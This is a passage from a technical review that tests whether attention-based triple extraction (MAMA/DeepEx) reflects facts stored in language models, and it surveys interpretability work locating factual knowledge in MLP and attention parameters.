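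These results weaken the first premise but don't refute it. On the balanced data set, always giving the most common answer would score about 1.7%, and BERT scored almost ten times that. Some of the difference may come from guessing the right type of answer, but the name must also affect BERT's answers.

Newer models have stored many facts. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with closed-book prompts on six relations. Accuracy rose with size in every family. Among the Pythia models tested, it rose from 13% in the smallest (160 million parameters) to 53% in the largest (12 billion). Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more of capitals and official languages right. Guessing from the prompt can't explain the result for capitals, because nearly every country has a different capital.

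All four sizes of GPT-2 had a recall of 0% when asked who wrote certain books, including GPT-2 XL, the model that gave MAMA its best scores. If the search returned (book, written by, author) from a sentence about one of these books, the triple would be correct, but GPT-2 could not have produced it without the sentence.

### The same facts with and without a sentence

A more direct comparison comes from Google-RE, a part of LAMA with 5,527 facts about where people were born, when they were born and where they died. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, tested BERT-large on the bare prompts and then added up to five sentences from Wikipedia that usually contained the answer. In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested DeepEx on the same facts. They gave it a sentence, the head entity and the relation, and it chose the tail entity from the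 sentence's noun phrases. The table shows how often each system's first answer was right, as a percentage:

| Facts | BERT-large, no text | BERT-large, with text | DeepEx, with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 16.1 | 70.6 | 67.8 |
| Date of birth | 1.4 | 98.1 | 91.0 |
| Place of death | 14.0 | 65.1 | 64.1 |
| Mean for Google-RE | 10.5 | 78.0 | 74.3 |

DeepEx searches the attention weights of BERT-large, so the first and last columns concern the same model, and we can estimate how many of the facts that DeepEx found could also have been in BERT's memory. Even if DeepEx found every fact that BERT could produce on its own, stored knowledge would cover at most 16.1/67.8 = 24% of the birthplaces that DeepEx found, 22% of the places of death and 1.5% of the dates of birth. By the definition of stored knowledge used here, the rest came from the text.

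A single prompt per relation may underestimate how many facts BERT has memorized. On the T-REx part of LAMA, automatically chosen prompts raised BERT-large's accuracy from 30% to 40%, although Cao and colleagues attributed the gain to prompts that fitted the answers in the data set. A gain of that size would be far too small to close the gap for birth dates, where BERT would need to do 65 times better.

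Added text also doesn't seem to work by helping the model retrieve stored facts. When Cao and colleagues added a passage that contained the answer, BERT's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.1%. When they added a related passage that didn't contain the answer, accuracy fell slightly, from 25.4% to 23.3%. If the text mainly aided retrieval, both kinds of passage should have raised accuracy.

In 2021, Wang and colleagues reported that DeepEx scored 66.0 on T-REx, while BERT with added text scored 62.6. They explained the difference by saying that BERT sometimes relies on its "wrong memory" and ignores the text. For example, given the sentence "Nicholas Liverpool died on 1 June 2015 in Miami" and asked for the place of death, BERT answered "London", while DeepEx answered "Miami". For the singer Nick Lucas, BERT named EMI as the record label, although the text said Brunswick.

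They counted this as an advantage of DeepEx, and it is one for extraction. But it counts against claim (b), because a method that recovered what BERT had stored would have returned London, which is what BERT produces from memory. DeepEx avoids this mistake because it can only choose from the phrases in its input.

The 2021 paper says the system uses a language model's "latent knowledge" about the task. This could just mean knowledge of how English expresses births, deaths and record deals, which is compatible with claim (a). The 2020 paper's stronger language about recovering factual knowledge is harder to reconcile with the "wrong memory" examples.

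### Controls that could separate the two

The Google-RE comparison shows that most of the extracted facts were not in memory, but not whether memory affects the score. Five controls could help to settle this:

| Control | Result if the weights reflect only the sentence | Result if they also reflect stored facts |
|---|---|---|
| True and false sentences of the same form | Equal scores on average | Higher scores for true sentences |
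| Invented names | As accurate as with real names | Lower scores and more rejected triples |
| Facts newer than the training data | As accurate as with older facts | Lower scores and more rejected triples |
| Uniform or shuffled attention weights | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Untrained model | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

The last two tests address claim (a). They can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, since both predict that damaging the attention weights will lower accuracy. If accuracy stayed the same, it would be coming from spaCy, the filters and the relation mapping, and there would be little reason to credit the model's attention.

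Wang and colleagues ran none of the five controls in their 2020, 2021 or 2022 papers. Their parameter studies always used attention weights from a trained model. No later study seems to have run these controls on MAMA's search either, although researchers have tried similar ones on other methods.

**True and false sentences.** Comparing "Dylan was born in Minnesota" with "Dylan was born in Paris" isn't enough, because "Paris" may attract more or less attention than "Minnesota" in any sentence. A swap solves this. Édith Piaf was born in Paris, so exchanging the two places gives two true sentences and two false ones from the same words. Suppose the score for head entity $h$ and tail entity $t$ is

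$$S(h,t) = a_h + b_t + m\,F(h,t)$$

where $a_h$ and $b_t$ are the effects of the two names, $F(h,t)$ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and $m$ is the effect of stored knowledge. Then

$$S(\text{Dylan, Minnesota}) + S(\text{Piaf, Paris}) - S(\text{Dylan, Paris}) - S(\text{Piaf, Minnesota}) = 2m$$

The effects of the names cancel out. With invented scores of 0.23 and 0.20 for the true sentences and 0.21 and 0.20 for the false ones, the totals differ by 0.02, so $m$ is half that, 0.01. One pair of people is too few to show whether memory has an effect, but the average of $m$ over several hundred pairs should be close to zero if it has none.

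The model must also be able to produce the facts in a closed-book test. If GPT-2 were tested on book authors, for instance, both versions of the sentence would be equally new to it, and the comparison would find nothing.

A positive result would need one more check, because a model can learn that the names "Dylan" and "Minnesota" often occur together without learning which relation connects them. For example, Dante was born in Florence and died in Ravenna. If "Dante died in Florence" gets the same boost as "Dante was born in Florence", the score reflects an association between the two names rather than a stored fact.

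**Invented names.** Testing with invented names is easy, but only one outcome is informative. If MAMA extracts relations about invented people as accurately as about real ones, it evidently doesn't need stored facts about them. If it does worse, the cause could be that unfamiliar names break into more tokens, or that the model processes them differently for some other reason. The swap is a better control because all its names are familiar.

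Fouilhé and colleagues mention that Spain defeated Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final. BERT dates from 2018, so it can't have stored the result. MAMA should still be able to extract (Spain, defeated, Argentina) from a sentence that says so, especially since "defeated" is the only word between the two teams. A proper test would use longer sentences and compare news reports from 2026 with similar reports from before 2018. The TAC KBP evaluation can't provide this comparison because it dates from 2013, before either model.

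**Uniform and shuffled weights.** Shuffling the weights within each row of the attention matrix preserves the row's total but destroys the information about which words belong together. Accuracy would still be above zero, because even a random choice of phrase in "Dylan was born in Minnesota" leads to a birthplace relation two times in three. Only accuracy above this kind of baseline is evidence that the attention weights contribute.

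*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) includes a random control of this kind for a different method. That method looks for relations in each attention head's value and output matrices, and counts a head as performing a relation if it reproduces at least 15% of the relation's word pairs. To check that this threshold wasn't too easy to meet, the study replaced the matrices with random ones that had the same mean and spread. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 real heads passed, compared with 5 of the random ones. In five other models, no random matrix passed.

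The method reads parameters without giving the model a sentence that states the relation, so any result above the random baseline must come from training. MAMA reads attention weights, which also depend on the sentence, so testing MAMA requires both a random control and a control for the sentence.

As a control, Chizhikova and colleagues tested their classifiers with an untrained model, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. But an untrained model lacks knowledge of both English and the world, so the result doesn't show which of the two the classifiers used.

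### Larger models and Wikipedia

Without these controls, Wang and colleagues relied on indirect evidence, first that larger models scored higher. They attributed this to larger models storing more facts, but a rival explanation is that larger models parse sentences better. If stored facts explain the higher scores, size should help especially on the two database tests, which concern well-known people and organisations, whereas better parsing should help on any set of sentences.

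The scores that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 make it possible to compare the gains in F1:

| Change of model | CaRB | Re-OIE2016 | TAC KBP | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base to BERT-large | +1.5 | +4.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Smallest GPT-2 to GPT-2 XL | +1.4 | +4.7 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

The largest gains are on Re-OIE2016, one of the two sets of hand-labelled sentences, and BERT gains almost nothing on the databases. This fits the parsing explanation better, but it isn't decisive because the tests use different scoring rules. On the databases, errors from spaCy and the relation mapping may also hide some of the improvement from a better model.

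The closed-book results of Fouilhé and colleagues suggest how large the effect of stored knowledge could be. Recall without any text increased fourfold from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. MAMA's F1 on Wikidata rose from 23.2 with the smallest GPT-2 to 24.4 with GPT-2 XL, which has 13 times as many parameters. The models and tests are different, but if the search measured what a model has stored, F1 would probably have risen more with model size.

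In 2020, GPT-2 XL beat Stanford OpenIE by 2.6 points on TAC KBP and by 5.6 points on Wikidata, where the text was English Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues attributed the larger gain to the world knowledge that models learn from training text such as Wikipedia, and to the larger collection of text, which lets the method recover more of that knowledge.

Most of this difference comes from which system GPT-2 XL is compared with. On Wikidata, GPT-2 XL led IMoJIE, the best competing system on that dataset in the 2022 paper, by 3.1 points, close to the 2.6-point lead on TAC KBP.

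The comparison between BERT and GPT-2 doesn't support the explanation either. BERT was trained on English Wikipedia, while OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's training text. If familiarity with Wikipedia produced the larger gain, BERT should have benefited more. But in the 2020 results, BERT-large's lead over Stanford OpenIE grew by 2.5 points between the two tests, while GPT-2 XL's grew by 3.0. This doesn't rule out an effect of memory, because GPT-2's training text will have included many of the same facts from other websites.

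Any extractor, even one with no stored knowledge, finds more facts in a larger collection of text.

### Signs of memory in attention weights

Attention weights do contain some trace of what a model has stored. The best evidence comes from *Attention Satisfies*, in which Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) asked three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 closed-book questions, such as what year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born. They measured how much the last token of the question drew on the player's name.

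They didn't use the attention weight alone for this. If $A_{Tc}$ is the weight that the last token $T$ gives to a token $c$ in the name, and $x_c$ is that token's vector, then the contribution through one attention head is

$$A_{Tc}\; x_c W^V W^O$$

where $W^V$ and $W^O$ are the value and output matrices. The length of this vector depends on both the attention weight and the information that it passes along. When the contribution from the player's name was large, the model usually gave the right year, and when it was small, the model was more often wrong. In comparisons of two model sizes, there were also questions where the larger model drew more on the name and only the larger model got the answer right.

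Yuksekgonul and colleagues then built a simple classifier that uses attention to the name to predict whether an answer will be correct. On more than 40,000 prompts, it predicted correctness about as well as the model's confidence in its answer did. It could also detect likely errors halfway through the layers, before the model had produced anything.

Plain attention weights also carried some of this information. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used them to predict how well known each player was, measured by the number of links on the player's Wikidata page. On held-out players, the predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.65 with the true values. The questions all had the same form, so the difference in how the model attends to famous and obscure names must come from training.

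This supports a weaker version of claim (b), in which attention weights give some indication of whether a model has stored facts about an entity, but not which facts. The weights on "Kobe Bryant" may suggest that Llama 2 will answer correctly, but the year has to come from the model's output, whereas MAMA takes it from the sentence.

The finding also complicates the use of MAMA's score. If famous names receive more attention, a triple about a famous person could score higher whether or not it is true, so a high score would reflect fame rather than a match with a stored fact. It is unclear how much of this signal MAMA would pick up, because it takes a plain mean over the last layer, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues used known popularity figures to fit their prediction to the weights from every attention head in every layer.

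### When the sentence and the memory disagree

Researchers have used false statements to test models' answers, but not to test MAMA's search. In 2023, Yu and colleagues told models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. The model could repeat the false statement or answer from memory. In 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment with 47,299 combinations of countries and false capitals and extended it to five other relations.

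On average, the 31 models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time. The share was 58% for official languages and 7% for company founders. Larger models relied on memory more often, partly because small models had nothing to recall. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore measured closed-book recall separately and found that it was close to zero for small models on some relations.

A model's answer can contradict the text, which makes it possible to detect when the answer comes from memory. MAMA doesn't allow this check, because from "London is the capital of Poland" it can return only a triple about London and Poland, or nothing.

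Yu and colleagues also reported that some attention heads promote the memorised answer and others promote the one in the text. MAMA's search currently averages all the attention heads in the last layer, which could mix the two kinds. If that division were stable, running the search once with the "memory" heads and once with the "context" heads might separate stored facts from stated ones.

Later work makes this less promising. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that attention heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between text and memory changes slightly. They also found that the effect of changing several heads at once isn't the sum of the effects of changing each one. So a head that promotes memory in one prompt may promote the text in another, and there is no fixed set of "memory" heads for MAMA to read.

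Whether a model answers from the text or from memory also depends heavily on how the prompt is written. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the form of the question could shift the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. In one Pythia model, inserting about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells between a false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered that share in some other models.

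The way a program joins a passage to a prompt can change how much the passage affects the model's answer. In 2020, Petroni and colleagues gave BERT misleading passages about a different person from the one in the prompt. Average accuracy fell by only 0.5 points when BERT's separator marked the passage off from the prompt, but by 12.4 points when the two ran together as one text.

Anyone who runs the true-and-false comparison on MAMA should therefore use several sentence forms, such as "was born in", "is a native of" and "comes from". It would also make sense to look beyond the last layer, starting with the second half of the layers, where Fouilhé and colleagues found that the models' preference for the memorised or the stated answer first became clear. They measured this in the vectors from which a model produces its answer, so the attention weights in those layers may not show the same preference.

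## Where language models hold their facts

Wang and colleagues searched the attention matrices because they believed a language model stores its facts there. In 2020 they had little direct evidence for this. Other researchers have since looked for stored facts by damaging parts of a model while it answers a closed-book question, by editing its parameters, and by reading the parameters without running the model. Most of their evidence points to the MLP layers. Some also points to the value and output matrices of attention heads, which aren't used to calculate those heads' attention weights.

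### Keys and values in the MLP layers

MLP layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a memory. If $x$ is a token's vector, $k_i$ are the vectors that make up the first of an MLP layer's two matrices and $v_i$ those that make up the second, the layer's output (leaving out constant terms) is

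$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; x \cdot k_i)\; v_i$$

In this scheme each $k_i$ is a key and each $v_i$ a value. If $x$ has dot products of 2, −1 and 0.5 with three keys, the layer outputs $2v_1 + 0.5v_3$. The names are confusing because an attention head also has keys and values, but it computes them anew for each sentence, whereas those of an MLP layer are parameters.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys match by sampling ten from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key sampled. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording. One key there matched texts that ended in "substitutes". Upper-layer patterns were more often about meaning, and included texts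 about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. The researchers turned each value into a ranking of the model's vocabulary and checked whether the top word was the one that came next in the key's best-matching text. The words almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, though most values still don't predict the next word in this sense.

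This study found patterns in text, and completing "in large" with "part" takes no knowledge of the world, yet later papers often cite it as evidence that MLP layers store facts. It also gives reason to doubt that a single key and value would hold a fact. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of each of its values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer as a module for retrieving knowledge, but only as one interpretation.

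### Tracing one fact through the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested facts more directly, mainly in GPT-2 XL. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the next word should be "Seattle", it works like this:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector of every token at every layer.
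2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they start from the same noisy input but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model carry on from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector contained information that the answer depends on.

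They repeated the third run for every token and layer on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a vector in the last layers at the end of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, since the model computes its answer from there. More surprisingly, restoring the vector at the last token of the subject (these papers' word for the head entity) also helped. At layer 15 of 48, it raised the probability by 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise.

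Next they restored the outputs of the MLP layers and the attention layers separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer made almost no difference. At the last token of the subject, the MLP outputs raised the probability by 6.6 points and the attention outputs by 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Restoring its outputs around layer 32 raised the probability by about 8 points, to 16.5%.

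Attention produced the largest gain in this comparison, but a large effect is not enough to show where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

A further experiment supports this order of events. The researchers restored the subject's vector at an early layer but held the MLP outputs for that token at their corrupted values, and the vector lost its effect. When they restored the vector at a higher layer, its effect depended little on the MLP layers that followed. Apparently the early vector identifies the Space Needle but doesn't yet contain the answer, and the MLP layers in between add it. Holding the attention outputs fixed produced no such change.

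Some facts don't fit the pattern. When the model named the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player", the token that mattered was "Windows", which makes sense because "Windows" is enough to identify Microsoft. When it placed the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, the word "Electric" made no difference.

Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing one MLP layer, with a method they called ROME. It treats the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a vector $k$ for a subject into a vector $v$ for what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they took the average $k_*$ that the layer computes for "Space Needle" and searched for a $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

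$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying the edited matrix by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, the intended output. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which vectors the layer usually receives, and including it keeps the edit's effect on those vectors as small as possible.

The method was tested on 7,500 false facts. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one for almost all of the original prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Each edit works in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's location does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

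### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

A knockout experiment blocks part of the model instead of restoring it. Researchers can block one attention link by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. GPT-2's mask blocks attention to later tokens in the same way. Geva, Bastings and colleagues used knockouts in 2023 to trace how a fact gets from the subject to the answer. In their account, MLP layers first add information about the subject to its vector, and attention heads in later layers then extract the requested attribute and carry it to the last token.

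Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, give an example of an attention head of this kind. They treated a model as a network of attention heads and MLP layers and tested the connections between them one at a time, removing those that barely affected the probability of the right answer. In GPT-2 Medium, the remaining "knowledge circuits" had less than 10% of the connections. On test facts, these circuits put the right answer among the top ten predictions 47% of the time, about as often as the full model (44%), while random circuits of the same size never did.

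For the prompt "The official language of France is", one attention head in layer 14 attended to the word "language" and promoted words such as "Language". Another head in that layer attended to "France", and its output already contained "French". This second head did more than copy the country's name, because the model gave "France" almost no probability at the end of the prompt in those layers. The MLP in layer 17 then combined the two outputs, and "French" became the top prediction.

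Another experiment by Yao and colleagues shows that such an attention head can get its information from an MLP layer. In one prompt, a head in layer 15 attended to the word "controller" and passed it on. They then used ROME, which changes only an MLP layer, to make the model answer "Intel". The head's own parameters stayed the same, but it now passed on "Intel".

They disagree with the 2023 account about timing. In the France example, "French" climbed steadily through the early and middle layers, whereas the earlier account described a late step that extracts it. They also found that the transfer can fail. For the currency of Malaysia, both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" had built up before an attention head in layer 15 passed on "Malaysian", and the model didn't give the right answer.

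### Facts in the parameters of attention heads

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, broadly describe MLP layers as storing facts and attention heads as moving them, but they add that an attention head can also recall information. As it moves information, the head multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix and an output matrix, which could turn "France" into something closer to "Paris". They still regard the MLP layers as the main place for recall because those layers have more parameters.

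In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva looked for such facts without running the model on any text. Their method, MAPS, calculates

$$M = E\,W^V W^O\,U$$

for each attention head, where $E$ contains the input vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary and $U$ turns a vector back into scores for those tokens. The entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" measures how strongly the attention head promotes "Paris" when it draws on "France". For most relations in GPT-2 XL, a pair counted as a success if the right answer was among the ten highest entries in its row.

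Only some of the 250 attention heads in GPT-2 XL that passed the 15% threshold hold facts about the world, because the study's 20 relations also include copying a name, giving a word's first letter and turning "big" into "bigger". Sixty heads passed for capitals, 50 for official languages and 24 for the companies behind products, and one head can count towards several relations.

The threshold for passing was also low. In the GPT-2 test, an attention head needed to promote the right capital for only seven of 43 countries. Some heads in other models did much better, and the best one in Pythia 12B promoted the right capital for 97% of the countries.

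When Elhelo and Geva removed the outputs of the highest-scoring attention heads at the end of the prompt, the model often lost the relation. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Full model | Without the matching attention heads | Without random attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Object to category (tiger, animal) | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

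Removing the attention heads for capitals did not reduce accuracy on the comparison tasks, which went from 0.89 to 0.90. This suggests the heads are necessary for capitals specifically, but that would also be true if they only carried the capitals from elsewhere in the model. The evidence that the heads hold the facts comes from their weight matrices.

In five of the six models, the researchers first passed the input vectors through the model's first MLP layer, which brings them closer to what later attention heads receive, so part of the link between France and Paris could come from that layer. In the sixth, Llama 3.1 70B, they got better results without this step. They still found 26 attention heads for capitals and 28 for languages in that model, which is good evidence that attention parameters hold some facts themselves.

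Results from editing also suggest that attention matters. Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, edited facts in the MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and then added small corrections to the outputs of selected attention heads. This improved every measure they used, by more than 10% in some cases. They chose the heads by training a classifier on each one's output to tell the new version of a fact from the old one, and the best classifiers were right about 80% of the time. High accuracy could mean either that a head stores the fact or that it passes on a fact stored elsewhere.

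### Early attention layers in Qwen models

Most of the tracing work used GPT models, and the results varied even among those. Meng and colleagues noticed that attention in the first layers mattered more in two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and suggested that attention parameters might play a larger part in storing facts in those models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They used 100 facts that the models completed correctly, a tenth as many as in the original study.

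In the restoration test, early MLP layers had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and the smallest Llama model. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models that derive from Qwen, early attention layers had large effects too. To check this, Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector but held one type of layer at its corrupted output, which they called severing. They chose the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared:

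| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, the opposite of what the restoration test suggested. The team then ran a knockout test, setting the attention or MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. They measured what share of the model's 50 most likely next tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Blocking early attention lowered this share substantially in Qwen, in agreement with the restoration test.

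They trusted the knockout and argued that severing fails for attention because information can route around the blocked layer. This is plausible, but the two tests also measure different things. Severing measures the probability of one correct answer, while the knockout measures how many words related to the subject the model produces. A model could produce far fewer related words and still give the right answer.

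The knockout is also ambiguous, because blocking early attention could stop the model from recognising a name even if attention stores nothing. In "Space Needle", for example, attention in the early layers brings information about "Space" to the tokens that follow. Choe and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the restoration test with 100 sentences whose subjects are a single token, so the model has no name to put together. The Qwen models still relied on early attention more than the GPT models did. But this repeat used restoration, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the knockout.

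Models within a family also differ. Blocking early attention caused a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. The number of attention heads, MLP layer size and vocabulary size didn't explain which models relied on attention. The study is a good reason not to assume that every model works like GPT-2, but with 100 facts and tests that disagree, it is weak evidence that Qwen stores its facts in attention layers.

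### How many facts fit, and how training puts them there

Two theoretical papers from 2026 start from what each part of a transformer can store. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how many parameters an MLP layer needs to store $F$ facts. They count a fact as stored if the layer's output for a subject has a larger dot product with the right answer than with any other answer.

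The minimum follows from counting. If each of $F$ subjects can have any of $F$ answers, there are $F^F$ possible sets of facts, and telling them apart takes

$$\log_2 F^F = F \log_2 F$$

bits. For 1,000 facts this is about 10,000 bits, and for a million facts about 20 million. If every parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as $F \log F$. Garcia and colleagues built MLP layers that reach this rate, assuming that the vectors for subjects and answers point evenly in all directions. They note that storing each fact in its own neuron would be less efficient, which fits the earlier finding that many keys contribute to each output.

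They also found that a stored fact can be unusable. In a transformer, attention has to extract the subject from the surrounding text, and the vector it passes to the MLP layer never quite matches the one that the layer links to the fact. The right answer must therefore score clearly higher than the alternatives. A narrow lead was enough when they tested the MLP layer alone, but not inside a transformer.

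In one test, researchers trained a one-layer transformer on who wrote which books, with the facts stored in a fixed MLP layer, and then replaced that layer with one in which 10% of the facts were different. Without further training, the model scored 0.999 on a measure that rewards changing the edited facts and leaving the others alone. The best existing editing method they compared scored 0.550. But these were small models, and the researchers had put the facts into the MLP layer. The result shows that a transformer can keep its facts there and use attention to look them up, but not that pretrained models do.

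Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, a different team from the one behind MAMA, analysed how facts get into the parameters during training. Their model has one attention head and no MLP layer, and they describe it with two tables. The first, $y_{o,s}$, gives the support that a word $s$ in the prompt lends to an answer $o$. The second, $z_s$, comes from the query and key parameters and sets how much attention the word receives. Under several simplifications, they proved that

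$$\left(\frac{z_s}{\eta_Z}\right)^2 - \sum_o \left(\frac{y_{o,s}}{\eta_Y}\right)^2$$

stays constant throughout training, where $\eta_Z$ and $\eta_Y$ are the learning rates of the two tables. So if a word's links to the answers grow stronger overall, the attention to that word has to grow too. A person's name, which goes with particular answers, ends up with more attention than a word such as "the", which goes with almost any answer.

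The sum runs over all possible answers, so $z_s$ measures how much a word reveals about the answer but not which answer it is, and two people with different birthplaces could have the same $z_s$. The table $y_{o,s}$ stores the birthplaces. In this model, the table comes from the attention head's value and output parameters, though Wang, Shang and colleagues interpret it as a simplified stand-in for the MLP layers of a real model.

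The theory was tested on invented biographies, including in tests with Pythia 160M, which has many layers. When the training text had one biography per person, the model learned to complete it but got the first token of the answer right only 15% of the time when the wording changed. With five differently worded biographies per person, it was right 95% of the time. The proposed explanation is that a phrase that occurs with many answers attracts less attention, which leaves more for the person's name. On this account, learning facts does change the attention weights, but the change is in which words the model draws on.

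### Locating an effect and locating a fact

Hase and colleagues found in 2023, according to Yao and colleagues, that success in editing a layer may not reliably show where a fact is, which calls much of this evidence into question. Meng and colleagues, for example, took the success of their edits as confirmation that the facts were in the MLP layers, because the edits worked best at about the same tokens and layers where tracing had found large effects.

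An edit could change a model's answer even if the edited layer doesn't store the original fact. Suppose that the link between the Space Needle and Seattle is in layer 10, and that an edit to layer 17 makes that layer output "Paris" strongly enough to override "Seattle". The model's answer changes, but the original fact is still in layer 10. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit to one of them is very weak evidence of which one held the original.

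Yao and colleagues saw signs of this in edited models. After the edit that introduced "Intel", the model also tended to answer "Intel" when they asked who created Windows Server. They suggested that edits may add a signal to the circuit without changing what it stores.

The case for MLP layers doesn't have to depend on editing. In the tracing experiment, which involved no edits, the subject's early vector lost its effect without working MLP layers. This suggests that these layers add something the vector lacked, but it doesn't identify the exact parameters. The MLP layers might also be converting information that is already there into a form that later layers can use.

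Reading the parameters directly, as MAPS does, gives stronger evidence. A random matrix would almost never link France to Paris and Egypt to Cairo, so if an attention head's matrices link dozens of countries to their capitals, the parameters used in the calculation must contain the association. However, MAPS works only for relations that pairs of single tokens can express. It also found the same relation in many attention heads to different degrees, which suggests that looking for one location per fact may be a mistake.

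The objection therefore weakens precise claims, such as that a given fact is in layer 17, much more than the broader claim that the facts are in the parameters, which is the one that matters for MAMA.

### The parameters that the search leaves out

Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the contribution $A_{Tc}\, x_c W^V W^O$, in which the attention weight $A_{Tc}$ is a single number that scales the rest. Suppose two attention heads both give "France" a weight of 0.6, but the value and output matrices turn "France" into "Paris" in one head and into "French" in the other. The model gets a different fact from each head, but MAMA would read the same attention weight from both.

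MAMA also uses only the last layer, so this is easy to test in principle. If someone replaced all the value, output and MLP matrices in BERT's last layer with random numbers, the model's answers would no longer make sense. But the attention weights in that layer wouldn't change, because the model computes them before it uses any of those matrices. MAMA would return the same triples with the same scores, so it cannot be extracting any facts stored in those matrices.

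Parameters in earlier layers can still affect the search, because they help produce the vectors from which the last layer computes its queries and keys. If an MLP layer adds information about Minnesota to the vector for "Dylan", then "Dylan" might give more weight to "Minnesota" when the word appears in the sentence. Stored knowledge would then affect the matching degree, and swapping the birthplaces of Dylan and Piaf could measure this effect. But the search would still take the word "Minnesota" from the sentence.

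## Checking whether a high attention weight matters to the output

The value and output matrices, which MAMA never reads, also determine how much a large attention weight matters. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote an attention head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $b^V$ is a constant vector fixed by training. They measured what token $j$ contributes by the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, which is the attention weight times the length of the transformed vector.

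Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.7 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, so its contribution has length 0.07. Another token has a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 2, so its contribution has length 0.4, nearly six times as large. Ranking the tokens by attention weight would still put the first one on top.

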